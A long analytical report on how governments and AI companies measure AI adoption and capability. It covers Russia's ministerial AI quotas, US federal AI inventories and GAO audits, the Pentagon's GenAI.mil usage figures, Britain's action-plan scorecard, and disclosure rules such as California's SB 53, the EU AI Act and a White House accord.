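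The mammogram quota also leaves out women who are never screened. Prokopenko put screening coverage in Russia at about 45%, compared with 72% in the United States and 80% in the Netherlands. If screened and unscreened women are equally likely to have cancer, and doctors find 80% of cancers in the women they screen, screening finds 36 of every 100 cancers. Using AI for half of the images would raise this to about 38, if it improved detection as much as it did in Sweden. Screening 50% of women instead of 45%, without AI, would raise it to 40.

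### Who supplies the figures

According to the news site SIA, the industry ministry plans to monitor its quotas through industrial companies' "digital passports", their records in a state information system. Inc. Russia, a business site, describes the passports as a way to verify the data. But if factories enter their own details, the data is still self-reported.

The government intends to track all federal and regional results online from 2027. This should make the figures much more timely than Eurostat's, but not necessarily more accurate. A mammogram count could come straight from hospital software, much as China's air monitors send their readings to the central government, but somebody still has to judge which factories count as having "decision support".

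Russia's digital ministry may end up both promoting AI and deciding how to measure its success. A draft decree would have the ministry coordinate all measures for adopting AI, CNews (2026) reported in November. The ministry would also draft proposals for assessing how effective AI is, according to the trade site Sostav. Neither report mentions an independent evaluator. If there is none, back-checks like those in Gujarat could compensate.

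### The plan for 2027–2030

A much larger set of indicators is meant to follow. In September, the government's newspaper Rossiyskaya Gazeta (2026) reported that the draft national plan for 2027–2030 has more than 170 indicators in 16 sectors, with 32 federal bodies responsible. In July, Grigorenko had spoken of 19 sectors, according to Interfax's *Показатели по внедрению ИИ разработаны для 19 ключевых отраслей экономики*. Officials may have merged or dropped some sectors.

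Regional governments will also have indicators. Kommersant's *Все ИИдет по плану*, based partly on a source close to the drafting, reports that an indicator will be compulsory if it concerns a regional project or if the federal government can't reach its own goal without the region. The rest will be voluntary, because regions differ in their budgets and in how far they have digitised.

Regions will also be able to connect to central federal AI systems. Kommersant's wording suggests that they can do this while carrying out their compulsory plans, whereas Inc. Russia understood that they must meet the compulsory indicators first. Under Inc. Russia's reading, poor regions could not use the federal systems to reach their quotas, so the regions that most need help would get it last.

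None of these reports mentions a penalty for missing an indicator. Grigorenko said only that the indicators would let the government monitor progress regularly and take "timely management decisions". Ministries still have reasons to want good results, since they answer to the president. In April Putin ordered the government to bring AI into medicine and report to him by 1 December, according to www1.ru (2026). Funding may also depend on the plan. Grigorenko told Vesti (2026) on 8 October that the plan had to pass this year because officials were already drawing up budgets around it.

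Grigorenko expected approval within a month, but the plan was still a draft in late November. The subcommittee had approved it and was sending it to the president's AI commission. On 24 November Mishustin said the draft was ready, RIA Novosti reported. Two days later Putin proposed approving "a national action plan in this area", according to TASS's *IN BRIEF*. Expert's *Владимир Путин предложил обновить стратегию развития ИИ до 2036 года* reports that he asked the commission to prepare it. He probably meant the same plan, though he didn't give its dates.

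The commission that judges the plan has conflicts of interest. Its members include the finance, economy and digital ministers and German Gref, the head of Sberbank, according to Meduza (2026). The three ministries probably have indicators of their own, and Sberbank, which develops and sells AI, could gain from quotas that oblige others to use AI. Grigorenko co-chaired the commission until November, when he became a deputy head of Sberbank's management board, Interfax reported.

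### Why officials want the indicators

Grigorenko said the plan would let the government judge AI by its real effect instead of by the number of projects. Officials also expect firm targets to help businesses plan their investments. A company that sells medical software, for example, can plan better if it knows that hospitals must process 50% of mammograms with AI by December. The draft also includes support for developers and proposes removing rules that slow them down, such as limits on data access.

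Putting one ministry in charge of each sector could also prevent waste. Lyudmila Bogatyreva, head of the IT division at the agency Polylog, told Kommersant that AI is expensive and that coordination should stop several bodies from developing similar systems.

The 2026 indicators are partly a trial run. Grigorenko's office said they would help set the pace for the next five years, so ministries may hold back in 2026 to avoid harder targets later, a problem known as the ratchet effect.

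The government plans to add economic indicators from 2027. Grigorenko said in July that these would focus on higher profits and revenue and lower costs. Such measures are closer to what the government wants than a count of firms using computer vision, but, as with productivity, many things besides AI affect them.

The result also depends on which costs the ministry counts. If a factory saves 10 million roubles in wages and spends 12 million on software, it can truthfully report savings of 10 million even though it lost 2 million overall. The ministry could avoid this by asking for net savings and comparing similar factories with and without AI.

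### Projects made "for the tick"

Several Russian experts doubt the indicators will lead to useful work. Inc. Russia reported that specialists at University 2035, a state-backed training organisation, and the Institute for Internet Research warned that ministries might meet their quotas with simplified systems or trivial projects. According to Channel Five (2026), Izvestia also suggested that ministries might show off successful pilots without seriously adopting the technology. Yaroslav Seliverstov of University 2035 nevertheless expected the indicators to improve public services.

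Bogatyreva thought the main danger was systems made "for the tick", which officials build and report but nobody uses. Alexei Efremov of the Presidential Academy, which trains civil servants, worried that poorer regions might find the compulsory indicators unattainable and comply only on paper. He therefore supported different requirements for different regions. If the government publishes figures by region, researchers could check whether the results cluster just above the quotas.

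An industry alliance that includes Sberbank and Yandex also pointed out that a ministry can't adopt AI on a company's behalf. It can only make adoption easier, for example by changing regulations or opening up data. A ministry could therefore do this well and still miss its quota, or meet the quota without doing anything because companies bought AI anyway.

Some officials share the experts' concern. Soslan Gabuev of the digital ministry said in October that an AI project raises questions if it doesn't change any measured result, Rossiyskaya Gazeta reported. He added that public services also need to consider things that are hard to quantify, such as people's trust. With more than 170 indicators, though, a minister will nearly always have some good results to announce. The government could prevent selective reporting by publishing the full list before 2027 begins and then reporting every result.

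Abu Dhabi has a more ambitious goal but simpler measures. It aims to be the first government to rely entirely on AI by 2027, and plans to spend 13 billion dirhams (about $3.5 billion) on more than 100 uses of AI in more than 40 government bodies, according to Emirates 24/7's *Abu Dhabi aims to become the world's first fully AI-powered government*. It is also giving 35,000 employees access to Microsoft's Copilot assistant. An auditor could check these numbers fairly easily, but they wouldn't show that the government relies entirely on AI, since 100 uses in 40 bodies average only about 2.5 each. An Abu Dhabi official said that the government's platforms complete more than 95% of service requests automatically. This measure is closer to the goal, but ordinary software can renew a permit automatically without AI.

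## How the United States and the United Kingdom report on their own AI plans

The American and British governments, like Russia's ministries, supply most of the figures on their own use of AI, but they publish enough for outsiders to find some of the mistakes. US civilian agencies publish a list of their AI uses every year, and the British government publishes a scorecard for its national AI plan. The Pentagon publishes the least of the three, although it has the most demanding deployment rules.

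These reports count different things. Suppose a tax office launches a chatbot. A government that counts actions can mark the launch as complete, while one that counts uses can add the chatbot to a list or report that 40,000 people have tried it. To measure results, a government would have to find out how many of those people got a correct answer and no longer needed to phone.

### What goes into an American inventory

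An executive order of December 2020 first required federal agencies to list their AI uses, and Congress wrote the requirement into law two years later. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House's budget office, sets the rules. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) requires agencies to list projects in development, pilots and systems in operation. Agencies must also list a discontinued use for one more year and mark it as retired. The rules exempt the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies.

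An entry has up to 23 fields. The agency describes the problem the AI should solve, what the system produces and what data it uses, and gives the start date and the supplier. It also lists the expected benefits, but there is no field for the benefits it measured after the launch. An agency that expected to halve its waiting times can therefore list the same benefit every year without reporting the actual waiting times.

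Nine more fields apply to deployed uses that the agency classes as "high-impact", meaning that the AI's output is the principal basis for a decision with serious consequences. The fields cover topics such as testing, independent review and appeals. Most are multiple-choice, so an agency can report that it tested a system without publishing the results.

US agencies report 20 common uses of commercial AI separately, including drafting documents, summarising reports and writing code. They list each use once, however many people are involved. According to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*, an OMB official said that more than three-quarters of the major agencies had given a leading chatbot to at least 10,000 employees. The headline total of individual entries leaves out much of that use, but it can include a research project with five users.

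### From 700 uses to 3,600

US federal agencies reported about 700 uses of AI in 2023 and more than 3,600 in 2025, according to *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) by Brookings, a Washington research institute. Brookings thought the growth probably reflected both clearer reporting rules and more use of AI.

Published figures for the growth in reported AI uses from 2024 to 2025 differ. Brookings put it at 69%, but GovExec's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) gives 105%, because it starts from 1,757 uses in 2024, whereas Brookings' percentages imply about 2,130. The 1,757 count may come from an early version of the 2024 list. The CIO Council's *Executive Order 13960 AI Use Case Inventories Reference* describes a version "current as of December 16, 2024", and agencies could have added entries later.

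NASA reported 18 uses of AI in 2024 and 425 in 2025, but a spokeswoman told FedScoop that neither the agency's strategy nor its actual use of AI had changed much. NASA had started to include research and development projects that it previously left out. This change in reporting accounts for more than a quarter of the government's increase.

| Comparison | 2024 | 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower 2024 total | 1,757 | 3,611 | 105% |
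| Total implied by Brookings | about 2,130 | 3,611 | 69% |
| The same, without NASA | about 2,110 | 3,186 | 51% |

The number of agencies reporting uses rose from 21 in 2023 to 41 in 2025, but this appears to explain only a small part of the growth in uses. Thirteen large agencies reported in both years, so the added agencies were nine midsize and 11 small ones. In 2025, midsize agencies averaged 48 uses each, and small agencies had 60 in total. If the added midsize agencies were typical, the new agencies account for about 490 of the 2,900 uses added since 2023, or roughly a sixth.

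The inventory total also includes systems that aren't running. Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026) reports that agencies had deployed or piloted 1,818 of the 3,611 uses, about half. FedScoop found that agencies had retired about 9%. An agency that starts ten projects and abandons them all still adds ten uses to that year's total, and they stay on the list for another year as retired.

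The government also changed which uses count as risky. Agencies had to flag AI that significantly influenced an outcome affecting people's rights or safety under President Biden, but under President Trump the AI has to be the principal basis for the outcome. The flagged share of the inventory fell from 16.5% to 12.3%. Brookings matched more than 1,000 uses across the two years and found that 32 had lost their flag and eight had gained one. Those that lost it include a system for sorting threats at FBI field offices.

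Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's rules, told FedScoop that it can be very hard to tell whether AI is the principal basis for a decision. It is easier to tell whether AI plays any part. The newer definition also makes it easier for an agency to avoid the extra questions if it wants to. Even among the deployed uses that agencies did report as high-impact, more than 85% lacked some of the required information about risks.

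### What the auditors found

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, has checked some of these lists against other records. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) reports that 20 of 23 large civilian agencies had about 1,200 current and planned uses of AI in the 2022 fiscal year, of which about 200 were in operation. Fifteen of the 20 agencies' lists had missing or inaccurate data. Two included systems that the agencies later decided were not AI.

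GAO's 2022 count of 1,200 uses is also a reason to doubt the fivefold growth since 2023, because it is higher than the public inventory's count a year later. GAO probably included entries that agencies hadn't released. The 2025 total is about three times GAO's count.

A more detailed audit covers the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the tax agency. According to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the IRS had 126 active AI uses in its internal inventory by June 2025. Of these, 42 had begun before June 2022, so by start date the number tripled. The true growth may have been smaller, since this method leaves out early projects that the IRS has since dropped. Comparing the 126 with the 10 uses the IRS reported in August 2022 would overstate the growth as twelvefold.

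Some AI uses took years to appear in the inventory. The IRS began work in November 2022 on a system for spotting employees who might misuse its data, but didn't add it until June 2025. Definitions also changed. Federal rules required agencies to list every regression model (a common statistical method) in 2023, but not in 2024.

GAO also found that more than a quarter of the IRS entries had no information about how the system would benefit the agency, and that the inventory left out several AI tools that IRS officials said were meant to help build criminal cases. GAO learned of these tools by reading other documents and interviewing the officials responsible, which a reader of the public list couldn't have done. The public list had 49 entries in December 2024, compared with 107 in the internal one. Most of that gap may be legitimate, because the rules allow agencies to withhold sensitive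 uses and some research.

The number of agencies that report AI use can be a poor measure of actual use, as the Small Business Administration's first inventory shows. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a separate audit published in May, found that the agency had used AI before 2025 but published no inventory until March 2026. Officials couldn't determine why. By the time the inventory appeared, the agency had paused all its AI use for a year except for seven pilot or pre-pilot projects.

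### The Pentagon's 30 days

The Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, has stricter deployment requirements than any civilian agency. In a memorandum of 9 January 2026, the Department of War (2026) set out a strategy to become an "AI-first" fighting force. Its best-known requirement is often summarized as requiring the military to field new models within 30 days of release.

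Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the department's digital and AI office to set up arrangements with suppliers that would enable it to deploy the latest models within 30 days of public release. The department must also treat this ability as a "primary procurement criterion" when it buys models. This is weaker than requiring deployment within 30 days, because a supplier could satisfy it by being ready on day 30 even if the department took another three months to deploy the model.

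The memorandum also has requirements with clearer deadlines:

- Seven leading projects, from drone swarms to office software, had to give a first demonstration with real users within six months.
- Every military department, combatant command and defence agency had 30 days to choose at least three projects of its own to follow them.
- One of the seven, a platform called GenAI.mil, is to put leading AI models in the hands of three million military and civilian staff, at all levels of secrecy.

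Project leaders must show their progress to two senior officials every month, and the AI office ranks the wider group of projects by speed and impact. A Joint Staff official reports to Hegseth every quarter on how the services are bringing AI into how they fight. These reports stay inside the department, which is also exempt from the OMB inventory, so the public has neither the monthly figures nor a list of the projects they cover.

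The memorandum directs that measures of AI usage and "mission impact" be the main basis for deciding which AI projects get future funding. Usage is much easier to count than impact, so project leaders may concentrate on usage, as Amazon's employees did when they ran AI on trivial tasks to climb a leaderboard. Exercises that don't "meaningfully incorporate" AI also face a budget review, which gives commanders a reason to add some AI whether or not it helps.

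One argument for pushing this hard is that AI models improve so quickly that a department with a two-year approval process would always be using obsolete ones. The White House also supports the Pentagon's emphasis on speed. Its *Fact Sheet* (2026) on a June presidential memorandum describes orders for "rapid onboarding" of the most advanced models from several suppliers.

The addition of OpenAI's ChatGPT to GenAI.mil gives a rough idea of how fast the department has moved. The department announced the plan on 9 February, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Adds ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026). *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported the rollout on 1 September, almost seven months later. A new supplier's first model probably takes longer to approve than an update, so the gap doesn't prove that the department missed its 30-day aim. A fair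 test would use later models from the same supplier.

The 30-day aim would be easy to check if the department published the date when staff could first use each model on each network. The department knows these dates, and anyone can look up when a company released a model. Each network needs its own date because a model might reach the unclassified network in 20 days and the secret one in 200.

### How many people use GenAI.mil

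The Pentagon has published many usage figures for GenAI.mil, which it launched in December 2025:

| 2026 | Published figure |
|---|---|
| February | Over 1 million "unique users" |
| May | 1.3 million users |
| 12 June | 1.5 million people using AI "every day" |
| Late June | Over 1.6 million people who "have used" the platform |
| End of June | 1.7 million users |
| September | More than 2 million users in one week |

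The June figures are hard to reconcile. DefenseScoop's *1.5M people use GenAI.mil, Pentagon CTO says* (2026) attributes the figure of 1.5 million daily users to Emil Michael, the department's chief technology officer. Later that month, the Department of War (2026) announced that over 1.6 million people had used the platform in its first six months. If both figures were right, more than nine in ten people who had ever tried the platform were using it every day.

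The number of prompts, or requests that users type, makes this even less likely. CDO Magazine's *Pentagon Expands GenAI.mil as AI Adoption Accelerates Across Military Operations* (2026) reports 1.3 million users and more than 57 million prompts by 22 May. That is about 44 prompts per user in five and a half months, or some 500,000 prompts per working day across the department. Even if nobody sent more than one prompt a day, only about 500,000 people could have used the platform on an average working day. Use may have grown quickly in the following weeks, but Michael was probably describing everyone who had ever logged in.

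The September figure is more useful because it covers a fixed period. Graham (2026), in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*, attributes it to the Pentagon's top AI officer. It equals 67% of the department's staff using the memorandum's count of three million, or 57% using Michael's count of 3.5 million. The figure came soon after the department added ChatGPT, when many people may have logged in to try it. Weekly figures would show whether they came back.

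The count of AI agents has similar problems. In its June announcement, the department mentioned "hundreds of thousands" of agents. At almost the same time, its AI chief, Cameron Stanley, spoke of more than 100,000, according to Edwards (2026) in *Cameron Stanley*. One figure may include all the agents people had created, and the other only those still in use.

Information about results is mostly anecdotal. Michael gave the example of a report to Congress that would take staff 200 hours and that AI could help draft in five. The department could test this claim by timing a random sample of reports written with and without AI. The times would need to include the hours staff spend checking the drafts and correcting errors.

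### Fewer people to test whether it works

Speed and usage don't show whether a military system works. For weapons, the Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation, which Congress created in 1983, is partly responsible for finding out. It oversees tests under realistic conditions and reports to both the defense secretary and Congress, so it doesn't depend on the people who run the programmes it evaluates.

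In May 2025 Hegseth ordered deep cuts to the office. He said they would save $300 million a year and that an internal review had found redundant work that slowed the delivery of weapons, according to Bloomberg Government's *Hegseth Cuts Staff at Pentagon’s Independent Test Office* (2025).

A year later, GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) found that the changes had streamlined some processes but reduced the office's capacity for oversight. Remaining staff told GAO they had taken on more programmes, or programmes in fields they didn't know well. They also lost access to test data for about two months when work stopped on a support contract.

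GAO's tables show civilian posts falling from 89 in May 2025 to 30 in June, then recovering to 45 by January 2026. The office's oversight list shrank from 265 weapons programmes to 173, a net loss of 92 programmes that the office no longer oversees. There were therefore about three programmes per civilian post before the cuts, nearly six just after them and just under four by January. The ratio improved partly because posts recovered and partly because the list was shorter.

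The cuts probably have little effect on the figures for GenAI.mil, because it is an office chatbot and not a weapon. They matter more for the strategy's military projects, such as drone swarms and AI agents that help plan attacks. The department may develop some of these through a faster route for prototypes called the middle tier of acquisition. Test office staff told GAO they worried that the armed services could use this route to avoid certain tests. As of February 2026, only 15 of about 110 middle-tier efforts were on the test office's list, according to a letter from members of Congress published by the Office of Senator Warren (2026).

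The armed services also run their own tests, which may be good. But relying on those tests means that a service that wants a new system supplies most of the evidence that it works, and Hegseth's memorandum lists testing among the possible "blockers" to eliminate. The public also has less information. The letter's signatories, who oppose the cuts, wrote that the department had removed all of the test office's unclassified annual reports from its website by the end of July.

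### Britain's 38 out of 50

The British government launched its AI Opportunities Action Plan, a list of 50 actions, in January 2025. A year later it announced that it had met its commitments on 38 of them. It also runs a public dashboard that tracks each action.

The score of 38 gives every action the same weight. Suppose nine of a plan's ten actions are to publish a strategy or appoint an adviser, and the tenth is to build a supercomputer. A government that does all but the tenth scores 90%. Officials also tend to finish the easy actions first, so the remaining 12 British actions may need much more than a quarter of the work.

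The wording of a commitment also affects when it counts as complete. A commitment to launch a programme is complete on the day of the launch, whatever happens afterwards. Three achievements in the UK government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2026) progress report show how much work can remain after a launch.

The first is the creation of AI Growth Zones, areas where data centres get easier planning permission and access to power. The government has designated five and credits them with £28.2 billion in investment and more than 15,000 jobs. But the same report lists taking the zones "from designation to delivery" as work still to be done, so much of the money and many of the jobs must still be promises. An outsider could check them later by counting finished buildings and people on payrolls. The figures imply about £1.9 million of investment per job, which suggests that the zones should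 be judged mainly on computing capacity.

The government has also worked with companies to deliver over a million free AI courses, and presents this as progress toward training 10 million workers by 2030. But one worker can take several courses. If every learner took one, the country is about 10% of the way to the target, and if the average learner took four, it is about 2.5% of the way. Neither figure shows whether anyone learned a useful skill. The government could get a better idea by giving a sample of a few thousand learners a short test before the course and another three months later.

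The government also claims to have met its target for deploying diagnostic AI nationwide. One-third of the National Health Service's chest X-rays, or 2.4 million scans, are now "AI-assisted". This exceeds the 25% that Russia's health ministry wants by the end of 2026, but both figures measure only how many images are processed. The report says AI is speeding up diagnoses and improving care, but doesn't give waiting times or the number of cancers found.

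Some of the British claims do concern results. The report states that AI has halved the time to treatment for stroke patients. Patients would care about this figure, but readers would need the actual times, and the times at similar hospitals without the software, to judge how much of the change was due to AI. The government also wants a new tool to halve the time councils take to decide the most straightforward planning applications. Councils know when each application arrived and when they decided it, so this should be easy to check if the government defines "straightforward" before the trial begins.

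Britain also aims to be the "fastest adopting AI country in the G7". Whether it meets this deployment target depends on adoption in the other six countries, and there is no agreed measure. The ranking could depend on whether the government compares growth in percentage points or proportional growth, and on whose survey definition of adoption it uses.

### Twenty times the computing power

The plan's most checkable goal is to expand public computing capacity twentyfold by 2030. The government's Compute Roadmap of July 2025 puts the goal at 420 "AI exaflops". An exaflop is a billion billion calculations per second, and "AI" here means calculations at a low numerical precision that still works for AI models. The implied baseline is 21 AI exaflops, a twentieth of the goal.

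To grow twentyfold in five years, capacity has to rise by an average of 82% a year, or double about every 14 months. Growth will be uneven because a supercomputer adds no capacity until it opens, so a year without growth would not mean that the plan was failing. But by 2028 or 2029, an outsider could tell from the machines on order whether the goal was still possible.

Even this goal's starting point is unclear. The progress report cites the opening of Isambard-AI, a supercomputer in Bristol, as evidence that the government is already keeping its promise. But Isambard-AI's advertised capacity is about 21 AI exaflops, the same as the implied baseline, so if the baseline is Isambard-AI itself, its opening can't also count as progress.

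The scope also varies between the main text, which refers to public sector computing, and the foreword, where the prime minister promises a twentyfold rise in "UK compute capacity", which would include private data centres. Comparisons also have to use the same numerical precision, since a chip can typically do about twice as many calculations per second with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones.

The report's other computing figure is a sixfold increase at Cambridge by spring 2026. This figure covers a single site, so it can't be compared directly with the twentyfold national figure. If Cambridge had 1 of the country's 22 units of capacity, a sixfold increase there would raise the national total to 27, a gain of 23%.

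More computing capacity doesn't guarantee useful results, since a country could buy 420 exaflops and leave half of them idle, or give them to projects that produce little. But a twentyfold goal with a fixed unit would at least let a critic show that the government had missed it, which is hard to do when the government only promises to "support" or "launch" something.

Britain's National Audit Office surveyed 87 public bodies for its 2024 report, *Use of artificial intelligence in government*, and found that 37% had deployed AI, typically for one or two purposes each. The following year, Parliament's Public Accounts Committee criticised slow progress on the government's public register of algorithms, which had only 33 records in January 2025. The register covers a narrower range of systems than the American inventory, but that alone doesn't explain the difference between 33 entries and about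 2,000. The public can learn more about the British government's progress on its plan than about which AI systems its departments use.

### What self-reporting does well

Despite these problems, self-reporting has value. It takes little work, because officials already know most of the answers, and it is much quicker than an audit. GAO spent almost two years on its review of the IRS, and its figures were nine months old when it published them. The British government published its scorecard about a year after launching the plan.

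Published self-reports also let outsiders find mistakes. OMB requires agencies to post their inventories as machine-readable files and forbids them to withhold an entry to hide inefficiency or prevent embarrassment. Brookings could therefore match entries from one year to the next and find the uses that had lost their risk label. FedScoop noticed NASA's increase, asked about it, and got an explanation. Several agencies revised their inventories in April 2026, around the deadline for meeting the rules on high-impact uses, and some added detail.

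Outsiders can best correct what an agency has published. They can see that an entry is blank or that a total has jumped, but they will rarely notice a system the agency never listed. Someone with access to contracts and staff has to look for those, as GAO did at the IRS. Agencies currently have little to lose from an honest inventory, because no budget depends on how many uses they report. If OMB rewarded long lists, agencies could easily split one system into five entries.

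OMB could make the inventory more useful by adding a single field where agencies report what changed, and how they measured it, for any system that has been running for a year. Many agencies would probably leave it blank at first, but the blanks would be public, and GAO could ask for the evidence behind a random sample of the completed entries.

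## What AI companies must disclose and whom they let in

Government inventories and scorecards describe systems that officials already know about. AI companies also use unreleased models internally. If a country aims to reach 95% of the best models' performance, or to stay nine months ahead of a rival, some of the models that matter most may be unreleased ones, which nobody outside the company can test without its permission.

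A state can learn about such a model if the law requires the company to report it, or if the company lets outsiders in. Lawmakers and companies set up nearly all of these channels to reduce the risk of disasters. A practical test of whether they could also track capability is whether an official could learn from them, within a month, that a company's internal model is well ahead of its public one.

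### The gap between internal and public models

The best public evidence on this gap comes from Anthropic, which supplied METR with internal data over about 11 weeks, from mid-August to late October 2026. The result was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. Anthropic had three unreleased models, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, which finished training between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

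METR estimated that since October 2025, Anthropic's models had been improving about 1.9 times as fast as before on the company's version of the Epoch index, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The blogger thezvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that an earlier estimate, which excluded the newest internal models, was about 1.7. Someone who saw only public models could have argued that Claude Mythos was a single jump and that the underlying pace hadn't changed.

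Anthropic staff using the company's most capable internal model also said they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, double the gain staff had reported a few months earlier with Mythos 5. These figures come from interviews and informal polls, and people judge their own speed badly. In an earlier METR trial, experienced programmers thought AI had made them 20% faster when it had made them 19% slower. The internal model is probably better, but the 12-fold figure shouldn't be treated as a measurement.

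The gap between companies' internal and public models can distort comparisons between countries. Suppose the best public Chinese model is six months behind the best public American one. If American companies' internal models are four months ahead of their public ones, and Chinese companies' are only one month ahead, the lag between internal models is nine months. If those two figures are reversed, the lag is three months.

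### The federal rule that ended in 2025

The United States briefly required developers of the largest AI models to report on them while they were still in training. Under President Biden's executive order of October 2023, developers had to report their training plans, how they protected the models' weights and the results of their safety tests. The order covered models trained with more than 10^26 calculations. A cluster of 20,000 chips, each doing a million billion useful calculations per second, would take about 58 days to do that many.

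The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets the president direct industry for national defence. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule requiring quarterly reports that would also cover work planned for the next six months. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025 (MeriTalk, *White House Aims for AI 'Action Plan' Within 6 Months*), before the department had finalised the rule. LawAI's *Insuring Emerging Risks From AI* called it reasonably likely that a future government would use the Act to oversee AI again.

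This rule would have come closer than any current American law to passing the one-month test, because officials would often have heard about a large training run before it began, though they would mainly have learned its size. METR was confident that Anthropic's acceleration did not come from faster growth in training compute, so an official who tracked only compute could have missed it. The safety test results would have been more useful if the company tested the model soon after training and did not wait for the next quarterly report to share them.

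### What three states require

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. It covers developers of models above the same 10^26 threshold, and most of its duties apply to those that also have more than $500 million in annual revenue. These large developers must publish a safety framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. When they release a new model, they must publish a report on its intended uses and summarise their risk assessments. They can redact trade secrets but must describe what kind of information they removed and why.

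The release report comes too late to reveal a model while it is still internal. A more promising rule requires large developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. They must do this every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose.

If a company finished and assessed a model on a random day in the quarter, the next summary would be due within 30 days only about a third of the time. Even then, the company could accurately report that the risk was low without mentioning that the model was far better than its public one. The summaries are exempt from public records requests, so a researcher checking a capability target couldn't obtain them.

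California requires faster reports for critical safety incidents. Developers have 15 days to report one, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, sets a limit of 72 hours. These deadlines start only when there is an incident, so a model could be a year ahead of its rivals without triggering one.

New York's law also applies to large developers with over $500 million in revenue, and the state has already opened registration for them, according to the payments news site The Paypers. The maximum fine is $1 million for a first violation in New York and for any violation in California. That is at most 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue. A company that wanted to keep a breakthrough secret for three months might be willing to pay that, although it would also risk its reputation.

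Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect in January 2027. The law firm Morrison Foerster describes it as the first state law to require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028. A good auditor might discover that a company had left an internal model out of its filings. But with one audit a year, the auditor could find this many months after the model was finished, and probably after the company had released it or trained a better one.

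None of these laws would help much in measuring progress toward a deployment mandate. A release report lists a model's intended uses and supported languages, but not how many people or firms use it. The state could learn that a model is intended for hospitals without learning whether any hospital has bought it.

### Europe's power to ask and to test

The European Commission can demand much more. Under the EU's AI Act, companies that offer general-purpose models must keep technical documents and give them to the Commission's AI Office on request. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 calculations poses "systemic risk". Providers of such models must also test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The threshold is a tenth of the American one, so the invented cluster of 20,000 chips would reach it in about six days.

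The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026. The AI Office can demand information and, if that isn't enough, test the model itself or appoint independent experts to test it. It can also ask for access to the source code. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with €20 billion in turnover could be fined up to €600 million.

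One duty, notifying the Commission, could in principle pass the one-month test. A company must do this within two weeks of a model reaching the threshold of 10^25 FLOP, or of learning that it will, so an official might hear about a model while it is still in training. But a notification about compute doesn't show how capable the model is, and by late 2026 companies were training so many models above the threshold that an official would learn little from one more notification alone.

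The Act also mainly covers models that companies place on the EU market. It exempts research and development before that point, so a company could argue that a model used only by its own researchers falls outside the rules. The argument is weaker if the same model writes code for products that the company sells in Europe. Until the Commission or a court decides such a case, officials can't be sure that companies will tell them about models used only internally.

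Access for outside testers is also loosely defined. The EU's Code of Practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the Act, calls for "appropriate" access for external evaluators. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out that the Code doesn't define "appropriate", and that evaluators often get limited access, information and time. They propose a common way to describe levels of access, so that readers could tell whether an "independently tested" model was tested for two days through a chatbot or for two months with access to the model itself and its training records.

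The AI Office can find out about adoption more easily than the American states. When it decides whether a model poses systemic risk, it may consider how many registered users the model has. The Act also presumes that a model has a high impact on the market once 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. The office could have grounds to ask for user numbers in some cases, but registered businesses don't necessarily use the model, and the office has no general power to collect usage data for adoption statistics.

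Employees who come forward may be the fastest source of information. A text in *AI Act Documents*, a collection about the European law, recommended that the AI Office set up a dedicated whistleblower channel with anonymous communication and clear rules on trade secrets. The Commission opened a reporting tool in November 2025. California protects certain employees who report a serious danger or a breach of the law, but that protection might not cover someone who reports only that a new model is surprisingly good.

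### An accord that sends reports to the board

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers of controls. Each company should monitor its models' capabilities and behaviour, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an outside auditor or evaluator, and have an independent board committee oversee the results.

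The accord created no new legal requirements. Trump called it "morally binding", and *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) described it as formalising industry self-regulation. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed it but told reporters it was only "a start".

The companies have since agreed to form the internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, and each company will aim to have its board committee meet by then to review compliance.

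Outsiders can easily check whether companies meet these dates, such as the December 31 deadline for naming an auditor. Learning about the models will be harder. According to the text published in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, the auditors assess whether controls are "operating as intended" and report to the board committee. The accord does not require anyone to publish the reports or send them to the government, so an auditor could know all about an internal model and have no duty to tell officials.

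The audits may also be hard to compare. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord doesn't establish a common auditor or testing method. If one company's auditor checks cybersecurity and another's checks whether staff followed procedures, both companies can report a successful audit, but nobody can use the results to rank their models.

The June executive order gives officials a better chance of seeing a model early, because companies can voluntarily share it up to 30 days before release. Engadget's *Trump signs scaled-back AI cybersecurity order* reports that an earlier draft would have allowed up to 90 days, while some in the industry wanted 14. Because the window is counted back from the release date, it doesn't cover a model that a company uses internally and doesn't release. State institutes likewise test only the unreleased models that companies bring to them.

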